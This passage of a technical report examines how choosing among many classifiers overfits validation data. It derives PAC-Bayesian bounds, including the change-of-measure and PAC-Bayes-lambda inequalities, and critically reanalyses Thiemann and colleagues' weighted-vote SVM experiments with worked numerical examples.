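In *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data* (1997), Ng reports that when a learner chooses from a large set of hypotheses using partly corrupted validation data, a hypothesis with a higher validation error can be a better choice than the one with the lowest. Ng's algorithm, LOOCVCV, ranks hypotheses by validation error and estimates how far down the ranking to choose. It consistently beat picking the hypothesis with the lowest validation error in the one domain that Ng tested, but a later review describes it as too cautious when there is little noise.

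Scheffer argues that selecting models by cross-validation helps only if the problems a learner meets have a suitable distribution. Otherwise, it raises the true error on average.

### How large is the harm in practice?

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), Cawley and Talbot argued that overfitting in model selection is too large to ignore when comparing learning algorithms, including those that minimize a performance bound, as PAC-Bayesian learners do. Even a valid bound does not guarantee that the learner has found the best posterior.

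*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measured the harm in seven public collections of tuning runs. Each run tried many configurations of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, and recorded the validation and test performance of each configuration. The winner at any point in a run is the configuration with the best validation performance so far. The paper checked whether the final winner had a higher test error than an earlier winner, and divided the increase by the largest reduction in test error that any winner had achieved over the first configuration. A value of 1 means that the final winner had the same test error as the first configuration.

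About 60% of runs had no such loss, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the gain. In about 10%, the final configuration was worse than the first. These shares exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001. One collection had almost no losses, while in two others more than half of the runs had some loss and over 15% ended up worse than they began.

Schneider and colleagues then analysed 14,400 random searches from one collection, each with 500 configurations, and estimated optimism and excess error separately. For a regularized linear model with 500 labelled points, 100 of them used for validation, the optimism was about 0.030 in accuracy and the excess error about 0.011. With 5,000 labelled points, their fitted model gives about 0.005 and 0.001. Repeated cross-validation lowered both, and both were larger for more flexible models such as boosted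 trees. The excess errors are probably somewhat too high, because the best test score among 500 configurations is also partly due to luck.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, studied what happens when researchers choose configurations on the test set they also use to report results. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. For each task they used eight architectures, with 30 runs per architecture and 30 random configurations per run. They drew new training, validation and test sets for every run. The validation and test sets were equally large, with about 500 to 11,000 points each. They picked the configuration with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set.

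Since the validation and test sets are interchangeable, the two winners have the same true accuracy on average, so the gap between their test scores directly measures optimism. The gap ranged from about 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points across the 40 combinations of architecture and task, and was smaller than the standard deviation between runs in 35 of them. It averaged 1.8 points on the language task with the smallest test sets and 0.12 points on CIFAR-10, the image task with the largest. Thirty equally good configurations with independent errors would have given gaps of about 4 and 0.5 points on the same two tasks.

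The CIFAR-10 configurations picked on validation data and those picked on the test set were also about equally accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar images, at 86.16% and 86.12% respectively. The two rules picked the same configuration in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs.

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every architecture on the test set, the top architecture stayed the same on all five tasks, and only two pairs of nearly tied architectures swapped places. When they tuned only one architecture on the test set and its rivals on validation data, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. Inflating every candidate's score by about the same amount does little harm to a ranking, but unequal inflation can decide it. The researchers sampled configurations at random and caution that search methods which use earlier results to choose the next configuration could produce larger gaps.

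## How does spreading the posterior lower the cost of selection?

The union bound includes a ln m term for choosing among m classifiers, whether the best one was far ahead or tied with fifty others. PAC-Bayesian bounds replace ln m with KL(ρ‖π), which is smaller when the learner spreads the weight over classifiers that did about equally well. The reduction is modest because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers that share the weight.

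### The change-of-measure inequality

The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality rests on a change-of-measure step that still needs a proof. Let f be any function that gives each member a number, and define new weights by tilting the prior towards members with a large f:

ρ_f(h) = π(h) e^f(h) / Z, where Z = Σ π(h) e^f(h).

Dividing by Z makes the weights add up to one. For any posterior ρ, writing out the KL divergence from ρ_f gives

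KL(ρ‖ρ_f) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[f(h)] + ln Z.

A KL divergence is never negative. This follows from Jensen's inequality for the logarithm, a concave function: −KL(ρ‖σ) = Σ ρ(h) ln(σ(h)/ρ(h)) ≤ ln Σ σ(h) ≤ 0. Therefore

E_ρ[f(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln Z,

which is the change-of-measure inequality. The two sides differ by exactly KL(ρ‖ρ_f), so they are equal when ρ = ρ_f.

In the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, f(h) is n · kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)), which is large when a member's validation error is far from its true error. With probability at least 1 − δ, Z is at most 2√n/δ.

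A uniform prior makes it easy to see how this replaces the union bound. Suppose that k of the m members all have f(h) ≥ t. Those members alone contribute at least (k/m)eᵗ to Z, so t can be at most

ln(m/k) + ln(2√n/δ).

With k = 1, this is the union bound's ln m plus a confidence term. With k = 20, the limit is ln 20 ≈ 3.0 lower, because twenty equally misleading members would make Z twenty times as large as one would.

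Duplicate classifiers show why the smaller penalty is justified. If a set of 2,000 members consists of 100 different classifiers, each in twenty copies, the learner is choosing among only 100. The union bound over the full list still gives a penalty of ln 2,000. A posterior that spreads its weight evenly over the twenty copies of one classifier has a penalty of ln(2,000/20) = ln 100, which matches the number of different classifiers. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) similarly calls the union bound quite crude when several hypotheses have very similar losses. It adds that the union-bound proof fails for a continuous set of hypotheses, where change of measure still works.

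### What a posterior costs

With a uniform prior, each π(h) is 1/m, so

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) ln(m ρ(h)) = ln m + Σ ρ(h) ln ρ(h) = ln m − H(ρ).

With a uniform prior over m classifiers, the KL divergence from prior to posterior is ln m if the posterior puts all its weight on one classifier, and ln(m/k) if it spreads the weight equally over k of them. If the learner leaves the weight at 1/m each, it has made no selection and the divergence is zero.

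*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) applies the same formula to language models trained on human feedback. The members are M saved versions of a model, and using the evaluation data to pick one adds exactly ln M to the complexity term.

For a non-uniform prior, Seldin splits the KL divergence into the average of ln(1/π(h)) under the posterior, minus the posterior's entropy. The average measures how complex the chosen members are according to the prior, and Seldin calls the entropy a "bonus" for avoiding selection.

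Seldin calls the general principle "active avoidance of selection". If two members have the same validation error, the data give no reason to prefer one to the other. Splitting the weight evenly between them leaves the average validation error unchanged and lowers the KL divergence by ln 2, which tightens the bound. Seldin compares bounds that measure the richness of the whole set to a buffet, where customers pay at the entrance and then take what they like. A PAC-Bayesian bound is like paying at the exit for the dishes taken. The union bound with equal weights is like the buffet, because its ln m term is the same whatever the learner does.

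The cost ln(m/k) depends only on the fraction k/m of members that share the weight. If a learner enlarges the set from 2,000 to 20,000 members and the number that tie for the lowest validation error grows from 20 to 200, the cost stays at ln 100 ≈ 4.6, while the cost of picking a single winner rises from 7.6 to 9.9. If the number of tied members stays at 20, both costs rise by ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

### A worked bound

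Write c for the complexity term, (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality limits kl(p‖q) to c, where p is the randomized classifier's validation error and q its true error. A refined version of Pinsker's inequality states that kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q) when p < q. Together they give q − p ≤ √(2qc), and solving for q and simplifying gives a closed form:

q ≤ p + √(2pc) + 2c.

When p is small, this bound is much tighter than the square-root form from the start of the report. If the members made no validation mistakes, only 2c would remain, which shrinks like 1/n rather than 1/√n.

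This example uses m = 2,000 members, n = 1,900 validation points and δ = 0.05, so the confidence term ln(2√n/δ) is 7.46. The table covers the case where every member that shares the weight has a validation error of 0.10.

| Members sharing the weight equally | KL divergence | Closed-form bound | PAC-Bayes-kl, solved numerically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.60 | 0.156 | 0.142 |
| 20 | 4.61 | 0.148 | 0.137 |
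| 200 | 2.30 | 0.142 | 0.133 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.136 | 0.129 |

Spreading the posterior over twenty tied members lowers the closed-form bound from 0.156 to 0.148. Each doubling of the number of tied members lowers it by a little under 0.002. Validating a single member on about 2,400 points instead of 1,900 would also lower its bound to 0.148. The reduction may be even smaller in practice, since on most of the datasets in the 2017 experiment only a handful of members held half the posterior mass.

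Seldin gives a union bound for one chosen member that uses the same kl divergence but has no ln(2√n) term, so its complexity term is just ln(m/δ)/n. In the example, it bounds the single member's true error at 0.145 in closed form, lower than the 0.148 for twenty members sharing the weight. The PAC-Bayesian bound is lower only if the entropy of the posterior exceeds ln(2√n), which here means a tie of more than 87 members. Seldin lists tightness among the advantages of change of measure over the union bound, but for a finite set and a tie among few members, the ln(2√n) term can outweigh the reduction from spreading the posterior. A learner can compute both bounds at tolerance δ/2 each and use the lower one.

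It is unclear whether the extra term is necessary. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, describe this as an open question dating back to Langford in 2002. They show that no bound from the standard PAC-Bayesian proof can be tighter, on average over datasets, than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without the term. If the term could be dropped, the bound for the twenty members would be about 0.136 and would reflect the full benefit of spreading the posterior.

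Critics have long suspected that PAC-Bayesian bounds offer nothing beyond union bounds. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) quotes a reply from Olivier Catoni, a founder of the field. He thought it worthwhile to allow continuous priors and posteriors, and argued that some refined bounds "could hardly be obtained with the only help of union bounds". Neither point matters much for the basic bound on a finite set of predictors.

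### The PAC-Bayes-λ inequality

The table covers exact ties, but real validation errors are mostly near-ties, so the learner has to decide how much weight to give a member with three extra mistakes. It could search for the posterior ρ that minimizes the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, but the bound is not convex in ρ, so the search may get stuck in a local minimum. According to Thiemann and colleagues, most papers therefore replaced the bound with a weighted sum of validation error and KL divergence and tuned the weighting by cross-validation. Thiemann and colleagues wanted a bound that a learner could minimize directly.

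Their derivation starts from q − p ≤ √(2qc). For any positive numbers x, y and λ, √(xy) ≤ ½(λx + y/λ). Setting x = q and y = 2c gives

q − p ≤ λq/2 + c/λ.

Moving the λq/2 term to the left and dividing by 1 − λ/2, which is positive for λ below 2, gives the PAC-Bayes-λ inequality:

E_ρ[L(h)] ≤ E_ρ[L̂(h)] / (1 − λ/2) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (nλ(1 − λ/2)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds simultaneously for all posteriors and all λ between 0 and 2. The only probabilistic step in its proof is the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, and the steps involving λ are algebra. The learner can therefore choose λ after seeing the validation errors. An earlier bound by Catoni also has a trade-off parameter, but it holds only for a value fixed in advance, so searching over several values requires a correction.

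For a fixed λ, the best posterior is the one that minimizes

λ × (average number of validation mistakes) + KL(ρ‖π).

The identity behind the change-of-measure inequality solves this at once. Set f(h) to −λ times the member's number of mistakes. The sum then equals KL(ρ‖ρ_f) − ln Z, and ln Z does not depend on ρ, so the unique minimum is at ρ = ρ_f. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) uses this short proof for a related bound. With a uniform prior, the best posterior is

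ρ_λ(h) = exp(−λ × mistakes of h) / Σ exp(−λ × mistakes of h′), summed over all members h′.

Many papers call this the Gibbs posterior. At λ = 0 it is the uniform prior, and as λ grows it approaches hard selection.

For a fixed posterior, the best λ follows from calculus. Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives the quadratic equation pλ²/2 = c(1 − λ), whose positive solution is

λ = 2 / (√(2n E_ρ[L̂(h)] / (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) + 1) + 1).

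This value is never above 1, and it reaches 1 only if the randomized classifier makes no validation mistakes.

For the twenty tied members in the example, λ is about 0.30, so each extra mistake multiplies a member's weight by e^−0.30 ≈ 0.74, and ten extra mistakes leave about 5% of it. With 138 validation points and otherwise the same numbers, λ would be about 0.69, and a single extra mistake would halve the weight. The posterior would still be less selective about error rates. A member with an error rate one percentage point higher makes 1.4 more mistakes on 138 points and keeps 38% of its weight, whereas on 1,900 points it makes 19 more mistakes and keeps less than 1%.

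### Alternating minimization

The best posterior depends on λ and the best λ depends on the posterior, so Thiemann and colleagues update them in turn:

1. Count each member's validation mistakes and pick a starting λ between 0 and 1.
2. Give each member a weight of exp(−λ × mistakes) and divide by the sum of the weights.
3. Compute the average validation error and the KL divergence of this posterior, and put them into the formula to get a new λ.
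4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the bound stops falling.
5. Put the final posterior into the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality and solve for the true error numerically.

Step 5 is valid because the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality holds for every posterior, and this inequality gives a slightly tighter result than the PAC-Bayes-λ bound. In step 2, exp(−λ × mistakes) can be too small for a computer to represent, so Seldin advises first subtracting the lowest mistake count from every member's count, which leaves the final weights unchanged.

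For example, suppose that 20 of the 2,000 members each made 190 mistakes on the 1,900 points and the other 1,980 each made 228, an error of 0.12. Starting from λ = 0.1, the procedure converges after three rounds.

| Round | λ in step 2 | Weight on the 20 best members | λ after step 3 | PAC-Bayes-λ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 31% | 0.241 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.241 | 99.0% | 0.297 | 0.143 |
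| 3 | 0.297 | 99.9% | 0.298 | 0.143 |

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) uses a similar procedure to train decision-making agents. It alternates between updating the posterior and updating λ in closed form, then substitutes the result into the original bound.

### When the procedure finds the lowest bound

No update raises the bound, so alternating minimization converges. It could still end at a local minimum, because the bound is convex in ρ for fixed λ and in λ for fixed ρ, but not in both together. Thiemann and colleagues substitute ρ_λ into the bound, which leaves a function of λ alone. If that function is strongly quasiconvex, meaning it has a single minimum and no other points where its slope is zero, the procedure reaches the global minimum.

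They prove that it has this shape if, for every λ from √(ln(2√n/δ)/n) to 1,

λ² × (variance of the number of mistakes under ρ_λ) < 2(KL(ρ_λ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)).

An alternative condition replaces the complexity term with the average validation error. The inequality fails when the posterior splits its weight between groups of members with very different mistake counts. In the example with 190 and 228 mistakes, the left side is at most about 6.2 and the right side is at least 14.9, so the procedure is certain to find the global minimum.

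Thiemann and colleagues also give a simpler test for a single valley when the prior is uniform, which requires only counting the "mediocre" members. With 2,000 members and 1,900 points, at most nine members may make between 3 and 379 more mistakes than the best one. The example fails this test, which is far stricter than necessary. On the eight datasets, a slightly relaxed version guaranteed a single valley for sets of only 23 to 160 members on average, but in the experiments the function was convex for every set size up to 2,000.

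The guarantee can fail. Thiemann and colleagues construct a set of about 2.7 million members, validated on 200 points, in which one member makes no mistakes and all the others have a validation error of 0.1. With δ = 0.25, the bound has two local minima, both close to 0.20. One is near λ = 0.5, where the posterior is spread over almost the whole set, and the other is near λ = 1, where the perfect member has over 99% of the weight. The procedure finds one or the other depending on its starting value. This kind of failure needs a set whose size grows exponentially with the number of extra mistakes the worse members make.

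The guarantee still holds at a local minimum, but it is looser than it could be. Since only one parameter remains, a learner can compute the bound on a fine grid of λ values and check for another minimum.

### Guarantee, optimism and true error

Spreading the weight over tied members always tightens the PAC-Bayesian guarantee, since the KL divergence falls and the average validation error stays the same.

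Spreading the posterior also tends to reduce optimism. In the earlier example of 2,000 members, each with a true error of 0.20 and 1,900 validation points, the winner's optimism is about 0.032. The twenty members with the lowest validation errors average about 0.176, so a randomized classifier that weights them equally has an optimism of about 0.024, a quarter less. Its true error is 0.20, the same as the winner's.

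*Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) proves that, for exponential weights with λ fixed in advance, the expected optimism equals the symmetrized KL information divided by λn. This information measures how strongly the drawn member depends on the data, and it is zero if the learner ignores the data.

Spreading the posterior does not necessarily lower the true error. In the setting where hard selection is optimal, with exchangeable members and independent noise, no posterior has a lower expected true error than the winner. Minimizing the bound can even raise the true error, because it trades a higher average validation error for a smaller KL divergence. In the earlier example, suppose the 1,980 other members had made 200 mistakes each instead of 228. Minimizing the bound then gives λ ≈ 0.24. Each of the 1,980 members gets about 9% of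 the weight of a best member, but there are 99 times as many of them, so together they hold about 90% of the posterior mass. The average validation error rises from 0.100 to 0.105, while the PAC-Bayes-λ bound falls from 0.143 for the twenty best alone to 0.138.

Whether this is a good trade depends on whether the gap of ten mistakes is real. The standard deviation of a single member's mistake count is about 13, so the gap could easily be noise, in which case spreading the weight does not increase the error. If the validation errors are accurate, the randomized classifier is wrong on 10.5% of new inputs, while any of the twenty best members would be wrong on 10%.

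Much heavier spreading can greatly increase error. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a related rule with an adjustable penalty on the KL divergence. If the penalty grows faster than the amount of data, the posterior stays close to the prior however much data there is. In their worst case, a tenth of the prior weight is on good classifiers and the rest is on poor ones. The randomized classifier's true error can then approach one half, even if the good classifiers never make a mistake.

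## How did the three rules compare in experiment, and how many classifiers held half the mass?

The random draw, the vote and the best single classifier nearly tied in an experiment reported in an appendix to a paper about training speed. In *PAC-Bayesian Aggregation without Cross-Validation*, Thiemann, Igel and Seldin (2016) asked whether many classifiers trained on tiny subsets of the data could replace one trained on all of it. The results below are from the 2017 version, which has Wintenberger as a fourth author.

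### The set-up

Thiemann and colleagues used eight datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for comparing learning algorithms. The tasks include recognizing poisonous mushrooms, telling the letter A from the letter B, and predicting five-year survival after breast cancer surgery (the Haberman dataset).

For each dataset, the researchers set aside a test set and trained m weak support vector machines (SVMs) on the remaining n points. Each SVM saw only r = d + 1 randomly chosen points, where d is the number of features. Skin and Haberman have only three features, so there they used r = √n. The other n − r points served as validation data for that SVM. The SVMs had a Gaussian kernel, whose bandwidth sets how close two points must be to count as similar. They drew each SVM's bandwidth at random from five values, each a hundred times the one before. They then computed the posterior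 weights by alternating minimization of the PAC-Bayes-λ bound, with a uniform prior and δ = 0.05.

The baseline was a single SVM trained on all n points, with its bandwidth and penalty for training mistakes chosen from 35 combinations by five-fold cross-validation. That takes 175 training runs before the final one. The time to train a kernel SVM grows faster than the square of the number of points. Even if it grew only with the square, training one SVM on 2,000 points would take as long as training about 2,400 SVMs on 41 points each.

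| Dataset | Features d | Training points n | Points per weak SVM r | Validation points n − r | Test points | Test error of the baseline SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 112 | 2,000 | 113 | 1,887 | 500 | 0 |
| Skin | 3 | 2,000 | 45 | 1,955 | 500 | 0 |
| Waveform | 40 | 2,000 | 41 | 1,959 | 500 | 0.06 |
| Adult | 122 | 2,000 | 123 | 1,877 | 500 | 0.15 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 200 | 35 | 165 | 150 | 0.06 |
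| AvsB | 16 | 1,000 | 17 | 983 | 500 | 0 |
| Haberman | 3 | 150 | 12 | 138 | 150 | 0.26 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 340 | 11 | 329 | 340 | 0.05 |

A larger m helps because it raises the chance that at least one weak SVM is good. The 2016 version proves this for an idealized case, in which a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes perfectly and the training subsets are independent. The probability that all m classifiers have an error above ε is then at most

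exp(−m (rε/(d − 1) − ln(2(d − 1)))).

If the expression in the outer brackets is positive, this probability falls exponentially with m. For ten features and ε = 0.05, the expression is positive only when r is above 520, more than the whole Breast cancer sample. The weak SVMs there had eleven points each, so the theorem does not explain their success. Thiemann and colleagues note that much smaller subsets worked in practice.

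The main experiments compared the weighted majority vote with the baseline as m increased from 1 to n. A fairly small m was enough for the vote to match or almost match the baseline, with much less computation.

### What the comparison found

In one appendix, the weighted vote was significantly better than a vote that gives every weak SVM the same weight, and about as accurate as the best single weak SVM. The random bandwidths probably explain much of the gap between the two votes. About a fifth of the weak SVMs get each bandwidth, and the most extreme bandwidths are 10,000 times larger or smaller than the middle one, so many of the SVMs are likely to be poor.

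Uniform weighting is the safest choice by the complexity term alone because it does not select among the classifiers, but it predicted clearly worse than the weighted vote.

The near-tie between the three rules comes from an experiment in another appendix, which used as many members as training points (m = n) and five random splits of each dataset. The vote's slight lead over the randomized classifier was not significant. In the introduction to the 2016 version, the researchers wrote that the vote "always performs better" in practice, but by 2017 they had changed "always" to "usually".

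Differences of a percentage point or two would have been hard to detect. With a true error of 0.26, the error measured on Haberman's 150 test points has a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. For Adult, with 500 test points and an error of 0.15, it is about 1.6 points. A paired comparison is more precise, because the error rates of two rules tested on the same points can differ only where their predictions differ. If the vote and the best SVM differ on 5% of 500 test points, the difference between their error rates still has a standard deviation of about one point by chance.

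The paper's error bars show one standard deviation over the five splits for each rule separately. They include variation shared by all the rules, such as a test set with unusually hard examples, so the bars of two rules can overlap even if one rule does better on every split. The paper does not report paired differences.

The baseline's test error rounds to zero on Mushrooms, Skin and AvsB. If the weak SVMs did nearly as well, all three rules had errors close to zero on these datasets, so their errors could hardly differ.

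Thiemann and colleagues also tested the choice of λ, which controls how much the weight is spread. They compared the λ that minimizes the bound with the best of nine values between 0.05 and 1.9, chosen on 50 to 600 extra validation points. The vote had about the same test error with either λ, even though the grid search used more data. This suggests that the bound's λ was not a bad choice for accuracy. The evidence is weak for the smallest datasets, since 50 validation points are hardly enough to distinguish similar values of λ.

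### The half-mass counts

Thiemann and colleagues give the half-mass count as one whole number per dataset and do not state how it relates to the five splits. The last column of the table, calculated from the count and the number of members, gives the lowest and highest KL divergence from the uniform prior possible with that count.

| Dataset | Members m | Half-mass count | Share of the members | Possible KL divergence |
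|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 2.8 to 6.9 |
| Skin | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 3.1 to 7.6 |
| Waveform | 2,000 | 3 | 0.15% | 2.6 to 6.2 |
| Adult | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 2.4 to 5.8 |
| Ionosphere | 200 | 2 | 1% | 1.6 to 4.6 |
| AvsB | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 2.4 to 6.2 |
| Haberman | 150 | 26 | 17% | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| Breast cancer | 340 | 12 | 3.5% | 1.0 to 2.7 |

On six datasets, at most four members held half of the mass. The two exceptions, Haberman and Breast cancer, have small validation sets, but that does not fully explain their higher counts, because Ionosphere also has a small validation set and only two of its members held half of the mass.

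### Why the counts differ

Each extra validation mistake multiplies a member's weight by e^−λ, so the number of members holding half the mass depends on λ and on how many members made close to the fewest mistakes. We can calculate λ from the number of validation points, the average validation error and the KL divergence. The next table gives estimates of λ for three datasets, using the KL ranges above and assuming that the randomized classifier's validation error was about equal to the baseline's test error.

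| Dataset | Estimated λ | Weight left after one extra mistake | Weight left if the error rate is one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.23 to 0.26 | 77–79% | about 1% |
| Ionosphere | 0.70 to 0.75 | 47–50% | about 30% |
| Haberman | 0.45 to 0.47 | 62–64% | about 53% |

Adult's validation set is large, so a slightly worse member loses almost all its weight, while on Haberman it keeps about half. Ionosphere is in between, but its λ is higher because its members make fewer mistakes. When the best members make only a few mistakes, as probably happened on Mushrooms, λ is around 0.9, and each further mistake removes about 60% of a member's weight.

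Haberman must also have had many near-ties, and a rough calculation shows how close they were. If the members' mistake counts follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, exponential weights move its centre down by λs², so half of the posterior mass belongs to the members below the new centre. Their share of all members is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −λs. For 26 of 150 members, λs must be about 0.94, which makes s about two mistakes.

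If the members had made independent errors at a rate of 0.26, s would have been about five by chance alone, and one or two members would have held half the mass. The much smaller observed s implies that the members tended to make the same mistakes. For members with equal true errors, s² is about half the number of validation points on which two of them disagree, so an s of two corresponds to disagreement on only about 6% of the points.

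This is plausible for Haberman, where 81 of the 306 patients in the full dataset died within five years. Always predicting survival therefore gives an error of 0.265, about the same as the baseline's 0.26. Weak SVMs trained on twelve patients may often have learned nearly the same rule. If so, the count of 26 would reflect many similar classifiers rather than varied ones.

### From low counts to similar errors

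On Skin, one classifier held at least half of the mass, and a classifier with more than half decides every vote. With a uniform prior, the classifier with the most mass also makes the fewest validation mistakes. The majority vote and the empirically best classifier were therefore the same rule, so they had the same test error.

When the count is two and the two heaviest members together hold more than half of the mass, the vote can differ from the best member only where those two disagree. For example, if there are two labels, and the two members each have an error of 0.20 and disagree on 8% of inputs, then both are wrong on 16% of inputs and at least one is wrong on 24%. The vote's error must therefore lie between 0.16 and 0.24, whatever the other 1,998 members predict. The same reasoning applies to counts of three and four, as on Waveform and Adult, but the heaviest members are then less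 likely to all agree.

Voting can reduce error substantially even when a few classifiers hold half the mass. For example, if three classifiers have weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, two are enough to hold half the mass. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the weighted vote is an ordinary majority vote of three. If each errs independently with probability 0.20, the vote's error is 0.104, while the randomized classifier's is 0.20. The near-tie in the experiment therefore also depended on the heaviest SVMs mostly making the same mistakes.

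The results on Haberman and Breast cancer suggest the same conclusion. With 26 and 12 members holding half of the mass, there were enough members for errors to cancel in a vote, but Thiemann and colleagues found no significant gain from voting on any dataset. The members may have made similar predictions, as the calculation for Haberman suggests, or the gain may have been too small to detect with 150 test patients.

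The randomized classifier also stays close to the best member for a reason built into the weights. Exponential weights minimize λ times the average number of mistakes plus the KL divergence. If all the weight were on the winner, this sum would be λ times the winner's mistakes plus ln m. The minimum cannot be higher than that, so

average mistakes − winner's mistakes ≤ (ln m − KL(ρ‖π)) / λ = H(ρ) / λ.

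For Adult, with the ranges above, the right side is between about 7 and 22 mistakes out of 1,877. The randomized classifier's validation error was therefore at most about 1.2 percentage points above the winner's, or at most about 0.4 points if the posterior was as concentrated as the count allows. The gap in true error is probably smaller, because luck lowers the winner's validation error more than it lowers the average. So a randomized classifier built this way would have come close to the best SVM on Adult even if randomizing offered no protection against overfitting.

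### One count, two very different KL terms

The half-mass count does not measure how the other half of the mass is spread, which strongly affects the KL divergence. Suppose m = 2,000 and the count is 2. If three classifiers have weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.78 and the KL divergence from the uniform prior is 7.60 − 0.78 ≈ 6.8. If two classifiers instead have weight 0.25 each and the other 1,998 share the remaining half equally, the entropy is 4.84 and the divergence is about 2.8.

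This second posterior has the lowest divergence possible with a count of two. In general, for a count of k, the minimum occurs when the k heaviest members share half of the mass equally and all the others share the rest:

lowest KL = ln m − ln 2 − ½ ln(k(m − k)).

Exponential weights can produce both kinds of posterior. Suppose there are 1,900 validation points, the two best members make 190 mistakes each, and λ minimizes the bound. If a third member makes about 10 more mistakes than the best two and the rest make far more, the best two get weight 0.49 each and the third gets 0.02. If all the others make about 26 more mistakes, the best two get 0.25 each and the remaining half is spread evenly over the others.

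The guarantees are almost the same, despite the difference of 4 in the KL divergence. Solving the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality gives 0.141 for the concentrated posterior and 0.142 for the spread one. Half the time, the spread posterior draws a member with 26 extra mistakes, which raises its average validation error from 0.100 to 0.107 and cancels the benefit of the smaller complexity term.

A low count can therefore come from a posterior that is barely spread out or from one that gives some weight to every member. Thiemann and colleagues did not report the entropy of each posterior, which a reader would need to work out how much the spreading contributed to the bound.

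### Does randomizing make a large m safer?

Thiemann and colleagues' safety claim combines a mathematical statement about the bound with a prediction about true error, and the evidence for the two differs.

Spreading the posterior over several SVMs does improve the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. On Adult, if the validation error is 0.15, the bound is 0.199 when one SVM has all the weight. When four SVMs hold half the mass, it is between 0.189 and 0.196, depending on how the other half is spread. But the union bound that uses the same kl divergence, without the ln(2√n) term, gives 0.191 for the single best SVM. So on this dataset, the count alone does not show that the randomized classifier had the better guarantee.

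The case is clearer on Haberman. With a validation error of 0.26, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 0.455 for a single SVM and between 0.406 and 0.418 for a posterior with a count of 26. The union bound for the single SVM is 0.424, so the randomized classifier has the lower guarantee by about one or two percentage points. These figures use the same validation error for both, but the best single SVM's actual error would be somewhat lower, which would narrow or remove the advantage.

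The experiments do not show that the randomized classifier had a lower true error than the best single SVM, or that the best SVM got worse as m grew. The researchers compared the two at only one set size per dataset, m = n. In the comparison with uniform weighting, they plotted the best SVM separately for Ionosphere and Adult and left it out for the other six datasets because it largely overlapped with the weighted vote. They reported no dataset where the best SVM fell behind as the set grew. Testing the claim about safety would require keeping n fixed, increasing m until the best SVM's true error began to rise, and checking whether the randomized classifier's error rose less.

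Setting m equal to n is also a mild test for the larger datasets. How much selection can overfit depends on ln m divided by the number of validation points. This ratio is about 0.036 for Haberman, with 150 SVMs and 138 validation points for each, and 0.004 for Adult. Adult would need around 10³⁰ weak SVMs to reach Haberman's ratio. The bandwidth and the training subset were also random. Overfitting can grow much faster when researchers design new members in response to earlier validation results, which they did not do here.

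Later work on choosing the settings of learning algorithms gives reasons not to rule out harm. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) notes that overfitting to validation data may become visible only after many configurations have been tried, and that the risk also depends on the search strategy, the kind of setting and the amount of data. Schneider and colleagues measured losses that show hard selection can go wrong, but they did not include a randomized classifier in their tuning runs, so their results do not show that randomizing would have helped.

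The argument for hard selection gives a reason to expect little difference in true error here, because each weak SVM gets a random subset and a random bandwidth, which makes the SVMs interchangeable before validation. But the argument also assumes independent validation noise, and the validation sets overlap heavily. Any two Haberman SVMs share about 92% of a validation set on average. SVMs with the same bandwidth may also err in similar ways. A randomized classifier could therefore still beat the best SVM in some cases, but the reported results don't show that it did.

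### The plotted bound and the lack of replications

The figures in the 2017 paper show the vote's test error together with a bound that Thiemann and colleagues called exceptionally tight. The vote's error stayed close to or below the baseline's, but the plotted bound is for the randomized classifier and does not itself limit the vote's error. They mentioned in the text that the bound for the vote can be twice as large. Seldin, one of the four authors, calls this way of reporting the bound "strictly speaking, incorrect" in his 2026 textbook.

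Under the assumptions above, doubling would give a guarantee for the vote of about 0.38 to 0.39 on Adult, where the baseline error is 0.15. On Haberman the guarantee would be above 0.8, which is worse than random guessing.

Seldin's textbook also has an exercise that asks students to reproduce the curves for the Ionosphere dataset. He recommends repeating the experiment about ten times and reporting the average with some measure of variation, and says "we have committed a sin" by not doing so in the paper. The curves of the vote's error against m, which come closest to a test of overfitting with a large set of classifiers, therefore come from single runs, but the comparison of the three rules at m = n used five splits.

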